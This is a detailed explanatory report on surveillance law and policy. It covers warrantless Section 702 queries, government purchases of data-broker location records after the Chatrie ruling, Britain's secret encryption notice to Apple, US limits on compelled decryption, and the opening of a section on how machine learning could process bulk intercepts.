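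Critics reply that a search changes whom the government is investigating. The government never had to justify collecting the cousin's messages, because the engineer was the target. If it then searches those messages to investigate the cousin, it avoids the warrant it would otherwise need. Similarly, police may seize a phone when they arrest someone, but the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that they generally need a warrant to look through it.

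The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident in Brooklyn who pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorism. Prosecutors told him only after his first guilty plea that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the government may collect an American's communications incidentally without a warrant. But it treated searching the stored data as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and sent the case back to find out what searches the agencies had made.

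In December 2024, trial judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that searching for Hasbajrami's communications without a warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment. The court unsealed the ruling the following month. The judge rejected the idea that collecting communications lawfully left the government free to search them as it liked. She still refused to exclude the evidence, because she found that officials had relied in good faith on the rules at the time.

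In February and March 2025, the FISA Court instead considered whether the programme as a whole was reasonable, including its limits on targeting, searching and sharing, without requiring each US-person query to pass its own constitutional test. It accepted that these queries intrude further on the privacy of someone who was never a target, but treated that as one factor in the overall balance. Strong rules elsewhere can therefore make up for the absence of a warrant, which DeArcy Hall's approach does not allow. Hasbajrami has appealed to the Second Circuit, and the trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

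### Practical objections and proposed exceptions

Congress could require a warrant even if the Constitution doesn't. The government objects on practical grounds that agents often search early, when they have a lead but not probable cause. They may also be searching for a victim, whom no judge could find to be a foreign agent or a criminal. Staff at the PCLOB say that US-person queries have helped to avert several threats to life and critical infrastructure since 2023, but the public version of their summary gives no details showing whether a warrant requirement would have kept the queries from helping.

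The new figures show roughly how often each problem might arise. ODNI estimates that 3,934 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 concerned Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations, and that the FBI used another 786 primarily to protect the person it was searching for. Agents would have probable cause for some of the first group, and many of the second might consent. The remainder, more than a third of the total, is harder to assess, partly because the FBI started tracking these purposes a month into the reporting year.

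In April 2024 the House of Representatives came within one vote of requiring a warrant, rejecting an amendment on a tie of 212 to 212. The amendment had three main exceptions:

1. an imminent threat to life or of serious injury;
2. the consent of the person concerned;
3. searches for known signatures of cyber attacks, such as a piece of malicious code.

The second and third exceptions answer much of the objection about victims, but they would be less useful if the FBI did not yet know who the victims were or had to search for thousands of companies before contacting them. The first exception would not cover an early lead that pointed to no immediate danger.

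A 2024 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee tried to reduce the burden by requiring the warrant later. Agents could still search for an American's communications, but would need a court order to read the content of any they found. Searches that found nothing would not need a judge's approval. Agents would still need probable cause to read messages, so the disagreement over early leads would remain. The Brennan Center also wants agents to get a warrant or an individual FISA order before reading Americans' messages.

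Any warrant requirement would depend on how the law defines a query. If an agency can treat a click on a participant's name as sorting rather than a query, its staff may not think they need a warrant. The American Prospect reported a suggestion that Congress extend the definition to any search for information about a US person, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved".

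## How US agencies buy personal data without a warrant

A warrant requirement for US-person queries would cover only the communications that agencies collect under Section 702. The FBI could still buy information about the cousin in Chicago from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal data. Data brokers have records on nearly every American, and US agencies are among their customers. Officials call the data brokers sell "commercially available information".

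### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose the cousin installs a free weather app and lets it use the phone's location. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways that location can reach a broker. In the first, the broker pays the app's developer to include its software development kit, code that sends the phone's coordinates to the broker, sometimes even when the app is not open.

The second way is through advertising auctions. When the app has space for an advertisement, an automated system invites bids for it. The invitation may include the phone's coordinates, its IP address and its advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone again. Many companies receive the invitation and can keep the data even if they lose the auction. The news site 404 Media obtained a document showing that some of the location data US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used came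 from these auctions.

Larger brokers combine data from many suppliers. One such broker, Gravy Analytics, served commercial customers, while its subsidiary Venntel sold to government. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) both bought phone location data from Venntel. By the time an agency buys the data, it may have passed through several companies, even though the phone's owner may have agreed only to share it with a single app, such as a weather app.

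The Federal Trade Commission found that one leading supplier to government was collecting more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). The data can be cheap. The same article reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for locations from tens of millions of phones, at most about two cents a phone, to study curfews and visits to schools.

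A broker's file may contain no names, only an advertising ID with a list of times and places. The cousin's trace might include these:

| When | Where the phone was | What a buyer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Most nights | A house in a Chicago suburb | The user lives there |
| Weekdays, 9 am to 5 pm | A dental practice | The user works there |
| Two Thursday mornings | A cancer clinic | The user, or a relative, may be ill |
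| One Saturday afternoon | A political rally | The user may support the cause |

Property records or a purchased address list would give the names of the people at the house. If three adults live there, the one who works at the dental practice is probably the one who carries the phone, and the buyer can then link that person's name to the visits to the clinic and the rally. This is harder in a block of flats, where many people share almost the same coordinates, but few of those people will also share a workplace. In January 2022, a panel of outside advisers told ODNI that buyers can often identify people in "anonymized" data by using other data on sale (ODNI, 2022).

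Agencies also buy data other than locations. Brokers hold credit histories, insurance claims, incomes and purchase records. *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* (Eddington, 2026) cites reports that immigration officials have used medical bills and airline passenger records. EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026) reports that ICE also has a multi-year agreement for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that compiles information about millions of people.

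### Why agencies say they need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't normally stop a private company from collecting or selling data. The dispute is about whether an agency carries out a search when it buys the data. For decades the third-party doctrine made that unlikely, because it holds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business.

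In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the third-party doctrine to two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over cheques and deposit slips that investigators got from the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to records of the masts a mobile phone connects to. Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records with a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, for which the government generally needs a warrant. The records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and people could avoid creating them only by giving up their phones.

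Agencies read *Carpenter* as a ruling about data that the government compels companies to hand over. The phone companies had to obey a court order, whereas brokers sell data willingly, and to other customers as well. The panel told ODNI that intelligence agencies therefore treated such data as publicly available and could buy it, even though the same type of information about millions of Americans was on sale.

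Resch reports that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compared buying personal data without a warrant to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting one. The comparison assumes that people keep a right to privacy in data a broker holds, as tenants do in a rented home. The government disputes this assumption.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars phone and internet companies from volunteering their customers' records to the government. But Moran's *Using the Current FISA Reauthorization Debate to Close the Data Broker Loophole* points out that these companies may give private parties records other than the contents of communications. A data broker can acquire those records and sell them to an agency that the company could not lawfully have given them to. Other federal privacy laws cover only particular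 industries or types of information, according to EPIC (2026).

### *Chatrie* and the purchase of location data

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to shorter periods and to records held by Google. In that case, police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymised locations for 19 phones within 150 metres of the building. Police then obtained two hours of movements for nine of those phones, including movements outside the area, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

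Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History service. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She wrote that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

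*Chatrie* does not settle whether agencies may buy similar data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* concludes that purchases may still fall outside the Fourth Amendment, while Resch thinks the government's position is now harder to defend. Each side can find support in the opinion. Its introduction refers to police intruding on privacy "when they demand the information", which supports the government, but its statement of the holding refers to police who "access" the data, which could include buying it.

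The quality of the data may also matter. Google recorded each phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with an average of 101 times in *Carpenter*. The Federal Trade Commission's figures for the large broker work out to about 17 signals per phone. The government could argue that a record this patchy deserves less protection. But the Court held that the amount of data does not determine whether there was a search, and a few precise GPS points can reveal where someone lives.

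Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the ground that the records were Chatrie's property. Google called them the user's information in its terms, let Chatrie edit or delete them, and promised to protect them from unauthorised disclosure. Someone whose weather app reserved the right to sell location data might have a weaker claim under this approach.

A future ruling against buying location data might not cover everything else that brokers sell. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked why phone locations should have more protection than bank records, which can be just as revealing. *Miller* still allows the government to get these records from a bank without a warrant. Alito asked the same about Amazon purchases and search histories. He was criticizing the majority, but his examples also show how much personal data the third-party doctrine may still leave unprotected.

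*Chatrie* may even make brokers more attractive to police. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Brokers still hold location records and can sell them without a warrant.

### The intelligence agencies' own rules

The panel's study remained classified until June 2023. ODNI released it after pressure from Senator Wyden and a records request from EPIC, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023). The panel found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying or what they were doing with it. Earlier attempts to find out from purchasing records had failed.

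The panel told ODNI that public availability no longer reliably indicated that information was harmless. Brokers now sold sensitive details about nearly everyone. An agency could once have obtained such details only by targeting a person, if at all. The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue their purchases, set standards for buying and using the data, and write more precise rules for sensitive material. It did not offer an independent view on whether the purchases were legal.

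ODNI published a policy in May 2024 and later replaced it with the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. In a memorandum, the U.S. Space Force (2026) dates the replacement to February 2025 and directs its units to follow it. The policy has stricter rules for "Sensitive CAI", which includes purchased data with a substantial volume of identifiable information about US persons. Data that reveals someone's health, religion or pattern of life can qualify in smaller quantities. A few months of phone locations from Chicago would almost certainly meet the definition.

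Before buying such a dataset, an agency must check its legal authority, try to find out where the data came from, and consider whether filtering or masking would reduce the intrusion. It must then judge whether the data's value probably outweighs the risks it cannot reduce. The head of the agency, or a senior official acting on their behalf, approves the purchase. In an emergency, the agency can buy first and complete these steps afterwards.

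The policy also exempts data that an agency buys only for research and development, if a review board or similar body oversees the work and the agency notifies ODNI. An agency could probably use this exemption to train a machine learning model on Americans' location data. It would have to carry out the full assessment before using the data for anything else.

No judge is involved, and the policy puts no type of data off limits. CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use of info* reported that a member of Congress made the same criticism of the 2024 version. The policy bans using the data to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to act against them solely for exercising constitutional rights. But it binds only the intelligence agencies, which do not include ICE or CBP.

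### The FBI director's testimony

Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans* reports that on 18 March 2026 Wyden asked FBI director Kash Patel to promise that the bureau would not buy Americans' location data. Wyden reminded Patel that the previous director, Christopher Wray, had testified in 2023 that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information in a way consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. He said this information had produced valuable intelligence.

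Patel did not say which data the FBI buys, but many news reports treated his answer as confirmation that it was buying location data again. MediaPost's *Sen. Wyden Calls For Law Prohibiting Feds From Buying Consumer Data* attributes that interpretation to Wyden. The interpretation is reasonable, since Patel was answering a question about location data and declined to rule out buying it. The bureau did not directly answer FedScoop's questions about whether it audits its data purchases.

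### Bills to ban the purchases

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain. Senators Ron Wyden and Rand Paul and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Warren Davidson introduced it in 2021, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (2026). The proposal has support in both parties, but Congress has not enacted it:

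| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | House of Representatives | Passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 |
| April 2024 | Senate | Rejected Paul's attempt to add it to the renewal of Section 702, and never voted on the separate bill |
| 2025 | Montana legislature | Unanimously passed a similar law for state agencies |
| May 2026 | House Appropriations Committee | Added a related ban to a funding bill |

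Biometric Update's *US Senate takes up bill banning government purchase of Americans’ data* reported that the Biden White House and law enforcement agencies opposed the bill in 2024. The narrower 2026 committee amendment would stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the federal firearms agency from spending money on such data, according to the Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026). It does not mention the NSA or ICE.

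Two broader bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would restrict both data purchases and US-person queries. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) urged Congress to pass one of them as part of any renewal of Section 702, but Section 702 lapsed in June with neither bill passed. In August, EPIC and other groups were still asking two Senate committees to advance the original Act.

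Supporters of a ban argue that the purchases undo earlier reforms. In Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups told congressional leaders that Congress had prohibited bulk collection of Americans' records under FISA in 2015, but that agencies had since bought similar, more detailed records. The coalition also warned that AI would make the purchases far more invasive, a concern that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had brought to public attention.

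Senator Tom Cotton replied to Wyden that the FBI should use data that anyone else can legally buy, according to The Washington Times (2026). Foreign intelligence services can buy it too, so under a ban, one of them could study the movements of American soldiers while the FBI could not buy the same data to see what it revealed. The panel had accepted part of this argument. According to The Washington Times (2023), it wrote that the agencies could not "willingly blind" themselves to the information, but warned that unrestricted access could give them more power than constitutional traditions allow.

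Cotton's argument is strong for counterintelligence but weaker for domestic investigations. Unlike an agency, an advertiser who learns that the cousin attended a rally cannot open a criminal case or refuse a visa. Buying the data also doesn't keep it from a foreign state, since a broker can sell the same file many times. Restricting what brokers may sell to anyone would address foreign access more directly. As Moran observes, a ban on government purchases would leave the databases in private hands.

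The main drawback of a ban would be losing the ability to look for unknown suspects. If the FBI had probable cause against the cousin, it could get a warrant for the phone company's records. It could not expect a warrant for the movements of everyone in a Chicago suburb, which is why Davidson calls such purchases a dragnet. Congress could also choose something between a ban and the present rules, such as the British approach, which lets an agency buy a bulk dataset but requires separate authority to keep it.

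## How governments compel access to encrypted data

Data brokers can sell an agency records of someone's movements, but they can't sell it messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. Tapping a cable doesn't help much either, because the agency can't read the encrypted data it copies. It may therefore turn to the company that runs the service, which either holds the keys or could change the product to obtain them. British ministers have an express power to order a company to keep the ability to remove encryption. The US government has no equivalent power, although several of its laws require companies to assist with surveillance.

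### What end-to-end encryption hides

Companies now encrypt most internet traffic between users' devices and company servers. If the woman in London emails her friend in New York through an ordinary provider, GCHQ can copy the email from a cable but will normally get only scrambled data. The provider, however, decrypts the email when it arrives and can give a government a readable copy. This helps explain why most Section 702 data comes from companies such as email providers rather than from cables.

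With end-to-end encryption, the provider has no readable copy to hand over. If the two friends use Signal or WhatsApp, the Londoner's phone encrypts each message so that only the friend's devices can decrypt it, and the company passes on the encrypted version.

Encryption leaves much of the metadata visible. Someone watching the cable can usually see which service a device is using, when, and roughly how much data it sends. Depending on the service, the company may also know who wrote to whom. When a US grand jury demanded records from Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. The same order might have revealed the user's contacts if served on another company.

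End-to-end encrypted messages are readable on the phones at each end. An agency can hack one of the phones, persuade a participant to hand over the conversation, or look for a backup. Hacking generally takes more effort per person than searching a store of intercepted emails, so end-to-end encryption limits how many people's messages an agency can read, even if it can read a particular suspect's.

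### Who holds the keys to iCloud

Backups are central to the British government's dispute with Apple over iCloud, the company's online storage service. Under the default setting, called standard data protection, Apple encrypts what people store but keeps most of the keys in its own data centres. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that Apple introduced in December 2022, leaves the keys for most data only on the user's own devices. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) lists several of the types of data it covers, and Apple encrypts a few others end to end by default:

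| Data in iCloud | Standard protection | Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Device backups, files, photos and notes | Apple holds the keys | Only the user's devices hold the keys |
| Saved passwords and health data | Only the user's devices hold the keys | Only the user's devices hold the keys |
| Mail, contacts and calendars | Apple holds the keys | Apple holds the keys |

Apple encrypts iMessages end to end, but a standard iCloud backup contains either the messages themselves or a key to them. If served with a valid legal order, Apple could therefore decrypt the Londoner's backup and hand over what both women wrote. It could do so even if the New Yorker has switched on Advanced Data Protection, because her messages are also in her friend's account.

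Advanced Data Protection still leaves Apple with some information about stored files, such as when the user last changed them. Because Apple no longer has the keys, it can't restore the data of someone who loses access to the account and has no working recovery method.

### How a technical capability notice works

A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the means of carrying out later warrants, or requests for communications data, quickly and securely. An agency still needs the appropriate warrant or authorisation each time it wants someone's data.

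According to the *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025), officials, including intelligence agency staff, are likely to talk to the company informally long before the minister gives a notice. The formal consultation that follows these talks must cover the design of the capability. The company can object that the demand is unreasonable, too expensive or technically impossible, and the minister must consider any unresolved objections.

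The minister must then consider the notice both proportionate and necessary to secure the company's ability to assist. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the minister must weigh the notice's likely benefits, the number of users, its cost, its technical feasibility and its other effects on the company. If the notice concerns encryption, the minister must look specifically at the cost and feasibility of removing that encryption. The minister must also consider less intrusive methods and the public interest in secure communications. A large number of users can count in favour of a notice because it increases the likely benefits, but it also means more people would be harmed if the new capability had a flaw.

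A notice can impose only the types of obligation that Parliament has approved in regulations. It can cover encryption applied by the company or on its behalf, but not encryption that users added themselves. If the Londoner encrypts a file with her own software before uploading it, a notice cannot make Apple remove that encryption. Companies with fewer than 10,000 users do not have to maintain interception or hacking capabilities, though they may still have to carry out individual warrants.

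Under the Home Office's code, a notice may require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption when it receives a warrant, rather than to remove it at once. A company that already holds the keys can therefore leave encryption in place for anyone not covered by a warrant. But if only users hold the keys, the company would have to keep a key itself, build some other way in or stop offering the service in that form.

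The double lock applies to these notices as it does to bulk warrants. Companies that receive a notice, and their staff, must keep it secret unless the minister lets them disclose it, for example to a lawyer. The government's main reason for the secrecy is that criminals might switch to another company if they knew what the authorities could do.

A company that objects to a notice can ask for a review. The Technical Advisory Board, a panel that advises ministers, examines the technical requirements and costs, while a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. The minister then revokes the notice or, with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval, confirms or changes it. The whole review must normally finish within 180 days. The company does not have to build anything to comply with the disputed requirements during the review.

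A minister can give a notice to a foreign company and require it to act abroad, but must consider whether compliance would break the law of the country where the company would have to act. The government can ask a British court to enforce the notice against a company outside the UK if it relates to interception or communications data, but not if it relates only to hacking or bulk acquisition. Even when the notice is enforceable, a foreign company with no staff or assets in Britain could probably ignore the court fairly safely, but Apple has both.

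### Changes under the 2024 Act

The government had told the UK Parliament that new technology and the growing amount of data held overseas could weaken the notices. Among other measures to address this, the 2024 Act bars companies, during a review, from making changes that would harm their ability to assist with warrants, authorisations or other notices under the 2016 Act. They can continue with routine security patches.

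Suppose a company plans to launch end-to-end encrypted backups in June. In May it receives a notice requiring it to keep its access to the backups, and it asks for a review. Before the 2024 Act, it could have launched them while it waited. Now it may have to delay the launch until the review ends, even if the minister eventually withdraws the notice. The government can ask a court for an injunction to enforce the delay.

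The Act also created notification notices, which require a company to tell the government before it makes specified changes to its products. According to Westminster Brief's *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)*, regulations define which changes are relevant. A minister must consider a notice necessary and proportionate before issuing it, but does not need a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

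A notification notice does not let the government forbid a change, but it can give ministers time to prepare a technical capability notice, and a review of that notice would then delay the launch. Apple warned before the Act passed that Britain might secretly veto new security features for users worldwide. The two powers together come closer to a veto than a notification notice does alone. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, asked the government to limit notification notices to changes that significantly affect lawful access and to define "negative effect" more narrowly for reviews.

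In one change that favours companies, a technical capability notice now expires after two years unless the minister renews it or adds further requirements. The government must therefore justify keeping an old notice, although the company still cannot tell its customers that the notice exists.

### Apple and the first reported notice

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January requiring a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. Later that month Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new users in the UK and said that existing users would have to turn it off. The Record quoted the company as saying it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to its products and never would.

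American officials objected quickly. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to members of Congress on 25 February that forcing Apple to build such access would violate Americans' privacy and create a weakness that hostile states could exploit. President Trump told The Spectator that week that the US had told Britain "you can't do this".

Apple took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Secretary asked the judges to conceal the parties and the subject of the case, and to keep the hearing off the public list (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). The judges thought an entirely secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step". They held the hearing in private on 14 March 2025, but on 7 April they published the names of the parties and the general subject. They declined to say whether the press reports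 were accurate. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals had brought their own claim the day before the hearing.

### The second notice and Apple's new claim

In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted officials saying that Britain was looking for a way out of the dispute with Washington. On 19 August, Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says the second order reportedly covers only "British users", and notes that this could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

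The reported difference in scope could change which users are affected. A notice based on citizenship would still apply to a British user in New York, whereas one based on location might apply to an American visiting London. Apple would also have to determine each user's citizenship or location before deciding what protection to offer.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decision *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld that refusal in response to a freedom of information request, relying on an exemption for information concerning security bodies. According to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, Apple brought a second claim in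 July 2026, which the Financial Times reported was against the UK-only notice.

Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the new case, record a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the issue further with Congress.

### The ruling of 19 November 2026

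The tribunal confirmed on 19 November that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The Home Secretary had argued that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. Judges usually accept such an assessment unless it is irrational or has another serious legal flaw, but the tribunal found that the evidence did not support this one.

The judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers about the order. The Home Office said its leak investigations had identified no government source, but gave no details of the investigations. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had harmed national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports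 that the judges also said anyone could find the answer by asking Google's chatbot.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The judges accepted that publishing all the material would damage national security, and they will decide later which details can become public. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, two of which the tribunal can hear entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the UK. The other is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, the ruling could affect other encrypted services. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with Convention rights more than its purpose requires.

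After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the authorities. That is a fair description for accounts with standard protection, but Apple does not have the keys to data covered by Advanced Data Protection. To help the authorities with that data, it would have to regain access to the keys or withdraw the feature.

Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in Britain. This may be true if the notice covered only the UK, but nobody outside the case can check without knowing its terms. Existing British users also still had the feature in late November, with no announced deadline for turning it off. For new users, the effect is much broader than that of any warrant, because even people no agency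 will ever investigate have lost the choice of holding the keys to their own backups.

### American limits on demands for decryption

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, the main US law on building surveillance into networks, requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. Regulators later applied it to broadband and some internet phone services. The Act does not make a company responsible for decrypting a customer's communications unless the company provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. It also does not let law enforcement agencies dictate the design of equipment or services, and its requirements do not cover information services such as email and online storage. The government therefore can't use it to make Apple keep the keys to users' backups.

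In 2016 the US government used the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise their powers, to seek Apple's help in unlocking an iPhone. The phone belonged to one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. It might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes rapidly by computer.

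Apple replied that Congress had never authorised courts to make a company weaken its own product, and that police elsewhere would soon want the same software. The government argued that it was asking for help with only one phone, and that the phone's owner, the attacker's employer, had consented to the search. In March 2016 the FBI found another company that could unlock the phone, and the government dropped the case. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drugs case, reasoning that Congress had considered such powers and chosen not to grant them. No appeals court resolved the disagreement.

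FISA is less explicit. An individual order can require a provider to give the technical help needed for surveillance, while disrupting its service as little as possible. Section 702 directives contain a similar duty, which continues for now despite the law's repeal. A company that holds the keys would generally have to supply readable data. Neither duty explicitly includes redesigning a product to create access the company doesn't have. In 2017, officials told Wyden that they could ask a company to change its encryption without the FISA Court's approval, but had not yet asked the court to force one to do so. These orders are secret, so the public may not know if that has changed.

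Governments can also demand a key from the person who has it. In Britain, someone who deliberately defies a formal demand to decrypt data can go to prison for up to two years, or five in national security and child indecency cases. US courts disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers passcodes. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2019 that a suspect did not have to reveal one, while New Jersey's ruled the other way in 2020. These demands are of little use for secret surveillance because they alert the suspect to the investigation.

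### The case for lawful access

Police argue that encryption should not put a suspect's data beyond the reach of a valid warrant. The British government compares a phone to a house or a parcel, which officials can search with a judge's permission, and says it never has direct access to a company's systems. The comparison has some merit, since investigators could obtain many people's messages from a standard backup before Apple offered backups for which it didn't hold the keys. Metadata can show that two suspects spoke every day, but it won't always show whether they were planning an attack.

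In April 2024 European police chiefs asked technology companies to preserve their ability to provide a suspect's data in response to a lawful request and to detect illegal activity, such as the exchange of child abuse images, on their own services. A technical capability notice of the kind reported in the Apple case would help mainly with providing data, because a warrant requires the authorities to know whose account they want. Child protection groups are at least as concerned about detection. If a company can't scan messages for known images, it may never discover the abuse that would have justified a warrant.

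Reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta began encrypting private Messenger conversations by default. Encryption limits what companies can see and therefore report. But Meta also started combining related reports, so encryption can explain only part of the fall. The figures don't show how many of the missing reports would have led police to a child in danger.

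### The security argument against it

Security engineers reply that a system cannot distinguish a police officer using its access from a thief. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists argued, for several reasons, that guaranteed government access would make everyone less safe. Modern messaging systems often delete keys soon after use so that someone who later steals a key cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access could require companies to keep those keys. It would also add complicated new software, in which mistakes are likely, and create a small number of keys that would be extremely valuable to steal.

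Past cases support this fear. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the lawful interception features of Vodafone's network in Greece to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone networks and copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance. Officials then advised people at particular risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

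These attacks involved phone networks, so they are only indirect evidence about cloud backups. A closer example is the theft of a Microsoft signing key, which Chinese hackers used in 2023 to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. Microsoft had not created the key for the police, but its customers were vulnerable because its systems could give someone else access to their messages. A service that holds its users' keys for lawful access has the same weakness.

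The risk has limits. Apple has held the keys to standard iCloud accounts for years, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen them all. Most people probably also benefit from being able to recover a lost account. This is a good argument for letting users choose to have Apple hold their keys, but a weaker one for denying the option of holding their own to a journalist or dissident whom a foreign intelligence service is trying to hack.

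Other governments may also demand any access system Apple builds for Britain. There is no technical reason such a system would work only for democracies, and Apple already adapts to local law. In mainland China, for example, a Chinese company operates iCloud and stores customers' data in the country. A notice covering only UK users reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since another government could demand the same access to its own users' data.

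Two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed a narrower method in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare. A messaging company would secretly add an official to a suspect's conversation, leaving the encryption intact. Because this would work on one conversation at a time, it would be harder to use for bulk surveillance than a store of keys. But a hacker or a dishonest employee who learned to use the feature could also join conversations without users knowing. Martin notes that Levy and Robinson also predicted that the details of any such scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply change services as a result. If the two officials were right, the Home Office's main reason for keeping notices secret is weaker than the department claims.

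## What machine learning can extract from bulk data

Once an agency has data it can read, its analysts' time is often the main limit on what it learns. Machine learning weakens this limit because a large language model (an AI model trained on very large amounts of text) can translate, sort and summarise messages far faster than a person. No agency has published a full description of its system, but commercial and academic tools show how one could work.

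### From a phone call to a searchable record

Suppose the NSA has collected a month of calls and emails from the engineer in Karachi, some in Urdu and some in English. A speech recognition program transcribes the calls, and a translation model puts the Urdu into English. Mistakes at this stage can affect later analysis. If the program transcribes the name of a port incorrectly, a search for that port may miss the call.

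Research results can make this step look easier than it is. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested how well a transcript identifies the person speaking. They used podcasts, removed noisy segments and background music, and kept only passages on which two speech recognition systems agreed almost completely. An agency can't be this selective, because it also needs to analyse a suspect's calls when the line is bad.

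Another program then marks the names in the text. In "Tell Bilal the rotors leave Karachi on Tuesday", it would label Bilal as a person and Karachi as a place. The system must then work out which Bilal this is, a task called record linkage. It compares details such as phone numbers, spellings, addresses and contacts, and gives each pair of records a score. A shared phone number raises the score much more than a common first name, which barely changes it. If the score is high enough, the system treats both records as belonging to one person.

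A low matching threshold will merge the files of different people, while a high one will leave a single person's records scattered. Wrong merges are particularly harmful because whatever the agency later learns about one person goes into the other's file. GCHQ has linked selectors to the wrong people before, even without using a language model.

### Searching by meaning

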